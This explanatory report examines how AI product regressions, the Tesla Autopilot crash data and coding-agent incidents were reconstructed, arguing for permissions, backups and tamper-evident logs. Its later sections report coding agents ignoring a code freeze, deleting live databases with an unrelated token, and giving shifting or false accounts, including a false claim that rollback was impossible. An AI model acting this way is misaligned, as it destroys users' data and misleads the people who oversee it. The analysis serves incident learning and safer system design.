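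When results are reproducible, testers can detect small declines with fewer trials by giving both versions the same tasks. The steady agent described earlier always solves the same 80% of tasks, so any changed result points to a change in the system. If the new version fails an additional 3% of tasks and solves no new ones, a test of about 260 tasks has an 80% chance of finding at least six new failures, enough to rule out chance at the 5% level. The erratic agent's result on every task is a fresh random draw, so using the same tasks doesn't reduce the number of trials needed.

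The tasks also have to be hard enough. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one model three times at each of three effort levels on each of two small tasks, one in programming and one in mathematics. All 18 runs got full marks. No number of further runs on tasks that easy would show how much a lower effort setting reduces quality on difficult work.

Running more evaluations helps only up to a point, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent evaluations each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The 3% drop that Anthropic linked to its length limit came from one evaluation in a broader set, so it is modest evidence on its own, though its appearance in two models makes a fluke less likely. Anthropic didn't say whether it meant 3 percentage points or 3% of the score. Reversing a short instruction has little downside,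 so the company could reasonably do it without being sure.

### Why staged releases, reviews and staff use did not help

Anthropic's engineers also make spot checks and release changes first to a small "canary" group. A small group provides few examples of a fault that affects one request in 125, and real users' requests seldom come with a correct answer to check against. The misrouting also did not grow sharply until Anthropic changed its traffic balancing more than three weeks later. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not connect them with the change, which looked routine.

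Overlapping causes made the complaints harder to interpret. In both episodes, the causes affected different users, models or platforms at different times. One person's sessions might improve on the same day that another's got worse, so the changes looked like random variation in quality.

Staff use was a poor check in 2026 because many employees ran a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug hard to reproduce. An unrelated change in how the program displayed thinking also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which a short automated test would not normally include. Human and automated code reviews missed it, as did several kinds of software test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find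 and confirm the cause.

A much simpler check might have caught the compiler fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known answer. The faulty code was meant to find the largest numbers in a list, which has a known answer, and it did so correctly on ordinary processors. Engineers could have compared those results with the TPU's for many batch sizes, and a single clear mismatch would have exposed the fault without thousands of trials. Such a test could still have missed the fault, which also depended on the operations that ran before and after this code.

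### Privacy against diagnosis

Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 these rules kept engineers from seeing the failed conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. Few customers would want the rules dropped, since conversations can contain company code or medical details.

Crosley's *Anthropic Measured What Works. My Hooks Enforce It* describes Clio, an Anthropic tool that classifies patterns in conversations without anyone reading individual messages. Such a tool might show that complaints about forgotten instructions doubled on a certain day. But engineers usually need the exact prompt and the server conditions to reproduce a fault, and a summary leaves these out.

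Voluntary feedback avoids the privacy problem but misses cases that nobody is watching. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that a person at the keyboard can correct a bad answer, while an automated pipeline may run several more tasks before anyone notices it.

### What one customer's session files showed

Claude Code stores session files on the user's computer, so customers had evidence too. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, used such files to support a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* notes that Claude itself generated the accompanying analysis.

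According to InfoQ, the analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. benvanik (2026) published a version of it, with its methods, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. In the records, which run from 30 January to 1 April 2026, the agent increasingly changed code without looking at it first.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
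|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Anthropic's account partly supports this, confirming that the default effort level fell on 4 March. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that effort affects how many files Claude reads, how much it uses tools and how many steps it takes, so one would expect fewer reads per edit at the lower setting. The caching bug may have contributed to the further rise in interruptions, to 11.4 per 1,000 calls after 24 March, though the records cover only the bug's first week. InfoQ says that the symptoms align closely with all three of Anthropic's causes, but one of them, the length limit, was introduced two weeks after the records end.

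The timing of the decline is harder to explain, because reads per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, before any of the changes that Anthropic identified. The analysis also estimates that the model's thinking had become about two thirds shorter by late February, based on the length of a signature attached to each block of thinking. Signature length and true length had a correlation of 0.97 in the 7,146 blocks where both were visible. Opus 4.6 reached Claude Code in February, which might explain a change in behaviour. Another possible cause is *adaptive reasoning*, in which the model decides how much to think. Replying on Hacker News to bcherny, the account of Claude Code's head, Boris Cherny, one commenter understood him to say that adaptive reasoning was allocating too little thinking. Anthropic's report does not mention such a fault.

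The user's workload also changed, from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to more than five across ten projects in early March. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the earliest period and about 15,000 in the last, so the baseline is small and may reflect a different kind of task. The workload grew mostly in March, so its growth does not explain the February decline well.

Other findings are less convincing. A script for catching phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote it in response to those phrases, so it may not have been running before 8 March. The analysis's inference that Anthropic rationed thinking when its servers were busy rests on differences between individual hours, one of which contains only 13 blocks. But the estimated thinking after 8 March was about 18% shorter outside working hours.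 Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models and, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), denies that the lower default had anything to do with limited computing power.

The session files were not enough to settle these questions because they recorded what Claude did on the user's computer, but not how Anthropic's servers had handled the request. Between 5 and 12 March the readable thinking also disappeared from the files, so the analysis had to rely on signatures. Anthropic held the rest of the evidence, as companies often do when a customer disputes what a product did.

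Even so, Anthropic credits people who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the repairs possible. Willison's short commentary on Anthropic's findings, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". Before Anthropic published those findings, users had little official information. On 14 April Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would not answer its specific questions on the record, and ten days later Fortune (2026) described users who felt "gaslit" by the company's response. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of degrading the product silently for seven weeks. That is fair for the caching bug but not for the effort setting, which Anthropic had announced.

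### A similar investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its own programming agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reported several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI removed it. Performance also fell each time Codex replaced a long conversation with a summary to save space, and more sessions were doing this. A fault in the software that constrains the model's choice of tokens made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

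OpenAI linked each user report to the hardware that had handled the conversation, so engineers could trace a reported failure through the whole system. They sorted through more than 100 reports a day. The company also moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers and tested every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards.

These measures still missed a fault that Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced to version 0.43, released on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Programs that Codex started did not receive all the settings from the user's computer, and fell back to other behaviour without an error message. Fitch explains that this happened only in public releases and only on computers configured in certain ways. The fault remained until January 2026, when he gave OpenAI the cause and a way to reproduce it. A fix followed the next day.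 Having employees use the public version is therefore a better check than having them use an internal one, but their computers may still differ from those of the customers a fault affects.

### Whether Anthropic's remedies worked

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the servers that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters. Six months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported.

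The 2025 remedies may still have served their original purpose. Anthropic had improved its monitoring of the servers, but the next faults appeared in the product built on top of them. The 2026 changes did not affect the API, the direct connection through which other companies' software uses Claude, so a test that sent requests straight to the API would not have encountered Claude Code's default effort setting or an old session with missing thinking.

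In April 2026, Anthropic promised that more staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run broad evaluations on each model whenever it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and would introduce risky changes gradually. To improve code review, it gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the surrounding code, and the model found the caching bug, which Opus 4.6 missed. The result is promising, but it concerns one bug Anthropic already knew about, and the company did not say how many false alarms the tool raises.

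There is little evidence on the later remedies. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic's reversal, and that using a script to counteract them improved the results. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is one user's judgement, and the instructions quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits that Anthropic withdrew.

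Anthropic did not promise in either report to publish figures on how many faults its new checks catch or how quickly. Customers can run their own checks, but these can easily miss small declines. If a shop ran 180 independent refund cases before and after each update, it would have about an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the success rate from 80% to 67%, but only about a 10% chance of noticing a fall to 77%.

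## The dispute over recorded data from a fatal Tesla crash

Users who complained about Claude Code's quality had session files on their own computers, but the people who sued Tesla over a fatal crash in Florida started with much less evidence. The car had recorded the crash and sent the recording to Tesla almost immediately, but Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find the recording. They first saw it in October 2024, five and a half years after the crash.

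Auditability is the ability to reconstruct later what a system did. It requires that someone make a record, that the record survive, that an outsider be able to obtain it and read it, and that there be a way to show nobody has altered it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, only the first of these five steps went smoothly.

### The crash and the verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible and must watch the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent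 down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

On 1 August 2025, the jury returned a verdict totalling $243 million against Tesla, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had settled separately. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the jury valued the losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had earlier refused to settle with the plaintiffs for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

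Judge Beth Bloom declined to overturn the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

### What the car kept and what it sent to Tesla

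After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer compresses its data into a file called a *snapshot* and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an "augmented video" that shows what the car's systems detected and the commands they sent to the car. The car in Key Largo also recorded ordinary camera video and diagnostic logs.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers received the snapshot and sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. A computer usually leaves a deleted file in place until it needs the space, so the snapshot was still recoverable, but writing new data to the unit could destroy it.

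That nearly happened about two months later, when Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. A technician connected the computer for the central screen to another Tesla, copied some data to Riso's thumb drive, and told him the data was corrupted. The snapshot was on the other computer, the Autopilot unit. The technician later testified that he had never switched that unit on, but Tesla withdrew the testimony after finding contrary evidence and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the visit. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching on the unit could start a software update and put the snapshot at risk.

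It is less clear what happened to Tesla's copy. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it from the central database. According to a summary of Law360's trial coverage, David Shoemaker, who manages the team, testified that he thought someone had deleted or moved the data by accident, but he did not know how or why. Yet Tesla has since accepted that the data was on its servers all along. The testimony and Tesla's later account could both be true if someone removed one copy, or its index entry, while the files remained elsewhere.

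### Why the plaintiffs could not get the recording

The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. The court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) includes Tesla's account of its search. When a snapshot arrives, Tesla indexes it by the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer. It then spreads the files across its servers and indexes them again by trip. Tesla searched both indexes and found the forward camera video and the logs but no snapshot, so it concluded that the car had never sent one.

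The search did not justify this conclusion, because a missing index entry can also mean that the index is wrong. The evidence against it was Tesla's confirmation of receipt, which was stored in the car's computer. The Highway Patrol had that computer, and neither side had examined it when Tesla told the court in May 2024 that it had nothing more to produce.

The plaintiffs obtained both units from the Highway Patrol in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to find out what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a self-described hacker known online as greentheonly, had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He strongly objected that switching it on was how someone would destroy evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to extract the data. In October, working from a forensic copy, he took only minutes to find the data, which had been marked for deletion,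 and a record that Tesla had confirmed receiving it. Tesla recovered more log data from the units after a joint inspection on 30 October, but it did not produce the snapshot.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence. They asked Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective. She refused on 14 April 2025. The evidence did not persuade her that Tesla had acted deliberately, and the plaintiffs had the data three months before the trial. But she found a "negligent failure to timely locate and produce evidence" and made Tesla pay what the dispute over the snapshot had cost the plaintiffs.

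The October 2025 ruling that sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations came from a different Florida lawsuit, though Electrek attributes it to the judge in this case. According to an earlier Electrek article, Tesla delivered about 123,000 pages in that other lawsuit four days before a hearing, and the judge called them "virtually useless."

Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, called the company "clumsy" and blamed a "perfect storm" of unlikely events. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data, because the data helped its case. Adam Boumel, for the plaintiffs, said too much was going on for it to be unintentional. Bloom's finding favours Smith's account, though she applied a very demanding standard of proof for bad faith. When the company under investigation holds the records, outsiders cannot tell an honest search that fails from a refusal to hand them over, and the plaintiffs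 were in that position for 17 months.

### What the recording added at trial

The plaintiffs also needed someone who could interpret the data. They complained that Tesla had supplied the earlier logs in an unsearchable format. Tesla had said it could not make an augmented video without the snapshot. Greentheonly made one in a few days. Assuming a constant speed of 62 mph (91 feet per second), the distances in the evidence correspond to these times before impact.

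| Event | Distance from impact | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| McGee could have seen the junction | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Radar detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds |
| The video shows a vehicle detected | 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot disengaged with a visual alert | 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| The video shows a pedestrian detected | 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

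Smith argued that the video showed how much time McGee would have had if he had been looking. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The recording is compatible with both arguments. On a dry road, a car needs roughly 160 feet to brake from 62 mph, so full braking at 170 feet might just have avoided the Tahoe. If the plaintiffs were right about the radar, the margin was much wider.

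By the time of the trial, both sides accepted that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but had not sounded an alert or used its emergency brakes. They still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. The car did not report why Autopilot had disengaged. No recording could establish whether McGee would have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have.

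Older records were also useful to both sides. In the three months he owned the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. This is evidence that McGee was careless, but also that Tesla recorded repeated misuse and did little to stop it.

### Whether anyone could prove the data was intact

Tesla did not dispute that the recovered snapshot was authentic, so both sides could argue from the same recording. Smith called it "amazingly helpful" in court, and Tesla stressed in later filings that the plaintiffs' experts had found the relevant data neither deleted nor corrupted.

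They had no equally good record of how people had handled the data. Tesla's witness could not explain what had happened to the server copy, and the technician's memory of the police visit proved unreliable. A tamper-evident log of every access and deletion could have answered most of these questions. It might also have protected Tesla by giving it a way to prove that any mistakes were honest.

### Tesla's arguments on fault and on appeal

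In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called McGee the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding, looking for his phone, and overriding the cruise control with his foot. Tesla argued that the car met or exceeded industry standards, had warned him repeatedly, and could not be expected to do what no other car could do in 2019. McGee accepted that driving safely was his job. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and monitored their attention poorly.

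The motion also asked for a new trial because of the evidence about the missing data. Three witnesses had testified only about that subject. Bloom ruled that this evidence could not justify punitive damages, but she refused to give the jury a corrective instruction. She also let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla considers this unfair because mishandling data after a crash cannot make a car defective, and because Bloom had already found no deliberate concealment.

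Nobody can be sure how much the data dispute affected the verdict, since juries do not give reasons. Tesla quotes Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, as telling the press that the jury understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two outside experts, Koopman and Nelson, instead pointed to Tesla's marketing and safety claims, though Koopman had not yet been able to read the trial transcripts.

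If Tesla wins on this point, the main penalty for mishandling crash data in similar cases would probably be whatever the judge imposes. Here the judge made Tesla pay the plaintiffs' costs, which were small compared with the $243 million verdict. A jury that hears about lost evidence may punish a company too heavily for it, but companies have little reason to improve their searches if they expect to pay only costs.

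Tesla's other main challenge is to the $200 million in punitive damages. It argues that Florida law allows no punitive damages here, or at most three times Tesla's share of the compensation, about $128 million. It also argues that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of that share, about $43 million. Florida, Alabama, Georgia and several business groups support Tesla on appeal. One of the groups, NetChoice, objects that a 2019 car was judged by current standards. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

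### Flight recorders and US crash-reporting rules

Aircraft manufacturers have much less control over the evidence after a crash. US airliners must carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, both built to survive a crash. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes custody of the recorders and reads them in its own laboratory. Manufacturers and airlines contribute expertise, but investigators don't depend on them to find the recording, whereas Corporal Riso had to take the car's computers to Tesla.

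The NTSB also investigates road crashes, but only a small fraction of them. Its findings can favour a manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Texas crash in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. That finding is more credible coming from the board than it would be from Tesla.

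Most new cars have a simpler event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data such as speed and braking. Federal rules require manufacturers that install one to make sure a tool for reading it is commercially available, but this requirement does not cover files like Tesla's snapshot.

US crash-reporting rules did not fill this gap in 2019, because the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, first ordered companies to report serious crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving in 2021. A version that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes involving driver assistance. These reports help regulators count crashes and choose which to investigate. But the company writes the reports, and they don't give an injured person the underlying data.

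### The case for restricting access

There are good reasons not to give crash data to everyone who asks. A car's cameras film bystanders, and its logs can reveal where the driver lives and how they drive. Under a 2015 federal law, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent or a court order to retrieve it. Recordings may also reveal how a company's software interprets the road, which competitors would like to know.

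These are reasons to control who sees the data, but they do not justify letting only the manufacturer hold it. Courts already protect confidential evidence by sealing documents and limiting who may read them. Bloom issued her sanctions order under seal. An independent laboratory could hold a copy of the data and release it only to the owner, the police or a court.

Raw data is also easy to misread. A box around a pedestrian in a video can make it seem that the software identified a danger, when it may only have detected an object outside the car's lane. The court's order lists one alert 66 seconds before the crash and no others until Autopilot disengaged, while Tesla counts one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The longer period could account for the difference, but the two descriptions give very different impressions of the car. The best protection against such mistakes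 is to give experts on both sides the same data, as eventually happened in Miami.

Companies may also record less if their records can be used against them. Lawmakers can prevent this by requiring a minimum level of logging, as the EU does for high-risk AI systems. Security is harder to reconcile with outside access, because the protections that stop a thief from reading a car's computer also stop an independent expert. Greentheonly says Tesla has tightened its controls so much that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today.

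## Coding agents that deleted company databases

AI agents that write and run code deleted live data at the software community SaaStr in July 2025 and at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. When an agent deletes a company's database, someone has to recover the data as well as find out what happened, so the harm depends on both resilience and auditability.

### SaaStr and the Replit agent

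Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. He was *vibe coding*, which means building an app by telling an agent in ordinary language what to do. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack (2025).

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code, and after nine days of work it deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It could do so because Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use, although SaaStr had assumed there were two.

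The agent changed its account of the loss. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that it first told Lemkin the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since his last login. Later the agent wrote that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked". It also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a *rollback*, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible.

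Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The statement about rollback was false. Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked, according to his post of 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY (2025). Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, writes that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. Replit's quick-start guide already explained that rollbacks cover database changes.

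SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal the deletion. But SaaStr also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, which could explain the false answer without deception. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because, as The Stack notes, Lemkin did not publish all his prompts or the full sequence of events. The Stack also thought "production" was too grand a word for what it saw as a quickly built pet project.

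NDTV (2025) reported that Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began giving apps separate development and live databases, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the loss, but doubted that the new mode would enforce a code freeze.

### PocketOS and the Railway token

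PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single request that took nine seconds. Most of the details come from a post on X the next day by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

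The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, an environment for testing changes before they go live, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains.

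Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it allows everything. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway made the broadest option the easiest to choose. These restrictions limit where a token works. The only way he describes to limit what its holder may do is for third-party apps, so Crane's complaint that a token for managing domains could also delete data still has merit.

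The deletion seemed to have taken the backups too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, but the firms had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up any backups.

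When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as a confession. The agent quoted two rules and, by its own account, broke the first, which was never to guess. The second forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent arguably violated the purpose of that rule but not its wording. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the public account comes from the customer and the hosting company.

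### Why an instruction is not a permission

An instruction in a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but can't block it, because the instruction is only part of the text from which the model generates its next action. A permission is a rule that separate software checks when a request arrives. If the shop's refund agent has a read-only database account, the database will reject a deletion regardless of what the prompt contained or how the model interpreted it.

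Even an agent that almost always follows instructions may not be reliable enough at scale. An agent that obeys a rule in 99.9% of the situations where breaking it would seem to help has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 such situations, if they are independent.

An agent can also break a rule because it is mistaken about the facts. If the PocketOS agent mistook the volume for a staging copy, an instruction never to delete live data might not have stopped it. Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". A token restricted to staging would have stopped the deletion, provided the two environments did not share the volume, because Railway's server would have checked which environment the volume belonged to.

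Instructions are still useful because they reduce the number of bad attempts and can express rules too subtle for a database to check, such as reading the whole complaint before refusing a refund. Permissions also fail when people grant too much access, as PocketOS did without knowing it. And an agent whose job includes deleting old records needs permission to delete, so it can still delete the wrong ones.

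### Five design choices that affect recovery

*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access it needs for its job. In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it among ten principles for managing agents. They conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. That seems right for the two incidents here, since every measure in the table below is older than AI agents.

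| Design choice | SaaStr on Replit | PocketOS on Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | One database for both | A staging environment, but a token that also worked on live data |
| Least privilege | Agent could change live data | Token covered the whole account |
| Confirmation of irreversible actions | Written warnings only | None for requests sent through the API |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | Earlier versions survived | Offsite copies survived |
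| Rollback | Available, though the agent denied it | 48 hours for deletions in the dashboard, none through the API |

Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply, such as a reply to a text message. This would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but Abdelwahab points out that customers' automated scripts rely on requests taking effect without further steps. People may also approve requests without reading them. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article claimed that vibe coders set their agents to confirm everything automatically.

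Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those sent through the API. Scripts still work, and nobody has to review each request in advance. The delay helps only if someone notices a mistaken deletion within that time, and it is a drawback for customers who need sensitive data deleted immediately.

Railway's staff already knew that API deletions had no such delay. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Two weeks later, Railway recovered PocketOS's data after the same kind of deletion. Customers can't plan around a backup if the provider's staff tell them the data is gone.

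The offsite copies also have limits. Another Railway customer accidentally deleted a database's contents but not its volume, and asked for the same help as PocketOS. A reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the two scenarios very different, because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume. A command that empties a table can look like ordinary database use to a hosting company.

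Rollback also discards good changes along with bad ones. Replit explains that a checkpoint saves the project's files, the conversation with the agent and the database's contents, so returning to it undoes later work on all of them. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes separate ways to return the development database to a checkpoint and the live one to a chosen point in time, with seven days of history on one of the paid plans.

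### Recovery time and the window of lost data

Engineers usually set two targets for recovery. The *recovery time objective* is the longest acceptable time before service returns. The *recovery point objective* is the longest acceptable window of lost data, measured back from the failure.

Suppose the shop backs up its orders at 02:00 every night and takes 40 orders an hour. At 17:00 an agent deletes the database, and at 20:30 staff finish restoring the backup. The shop was down for three and a half hours and lost 15 hours of data, or about 600 orders. If its targets were at most four hours of downtime and one hour of lost data, it met the downtime target but missed the data target by 14 hours. Faster staff could have shortened the outage, but saving more orders would have required more frequent backups.

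Mistakes that nobody notices for a while are harder to undo. Railway's *Backups* lists daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 and monthly copies kept for 89. If an agent corrupts the shop's prices and staff notice ten days later, every daily copy contains the wrong prices. The newest clean copy is a weekly one made up to seven days before the mistake, so restoring it could erase up to 17 days of orders.

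Railway also offers *point-in-time recovery*, which continuously archives changes to the database in separate storage and can restore the database to any moment in the archive. The shop could restore its database to the minute before the prices changed, but it would still have to copy ten days of good orders back in.

The newest backup that Crane could use for PocketOS was missing three months of data. PocketOS recovered all its data after about three days, but from copies that Crane hadn't known about and couldn't restore without Railway. A company can rely on its recovery targets only if it has practised restoring from a backup it controls. SaaStr adds that the restore procedure shouldn't depend on an AI system's statements about it.

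### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

When someone asks an agent why it deleted a database, the model generates new text from the conversation so far, including the question, which often implies the agent did something wrong. If the earlier steps are still in the conversation, the agent can report accurately which command it ran. But the model keeps no separate record of the calculations that produced the command, so its explanation of why it ran the command may be only a plausible story. After an accident, people often say they panicked, and a model trained on human writing can produce the same phrase whether or not anything like panic occurred.

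Other evidence can confirm or disprove some of an agent's statements. Database records can show whether it ran a command, and Lemkin disproved the statement about rollback by trying a rollback. Nothing published about either incident can confirm that an agent panicked or guessed. Lemkin told Nolan that he would have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion if he had known what he knows now.

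Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model is not yet responding to an accusation. If the PocketOS agent had written that the volume belonged to staging before it sent the request, a mistake about the environment would be a more likely explanation. But a model can leave out something that influenced it, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced the action. Engineers could test the explanation by running the same task many times against a simulated Railway, with the volume clearly labelled as live data in half the runs. If the label made deletions much rarer, confusion about the environment probably contributed.

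Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct events as well, as METR did in its brief independent investigation of OpenAI agents in August 2026.

### Recording a run so that changes are detectable

An agent's run is easier to reconstruct if software outside the agent's control records it as it happens. A useful log includes the agent's inputs, the exact model version and settings, every tool call and its result, and any approvals. At PocketOS, it would show which file the token came from and how Railway's server responded. It would also contain the token unless the recording software masked it.

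To make changes detectable, a recorder can calculate a *seal* for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's seal. With H as a function that turns any data into a short fixed-length code called a *hash*, the rule is roughly:

seal_i = H(i, entry_i, seal_(i−1))

In a toy version, the system multiplies the previous seal by 7, adds the amount in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits as the new seal. The first entry has no previous seal, so its seal is the amount. In this example, an employee approves a €40 refund but the agent pays €400. Someone later changes the approval to €400 to hide the mistake.

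| Entry | Original amount | Original seal | Seal after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer claims a refund | €400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2. Employee approves a refund | €40 | 840 | 200 |
| 3. Agent pays the customer | €400 | 280 | 800 |

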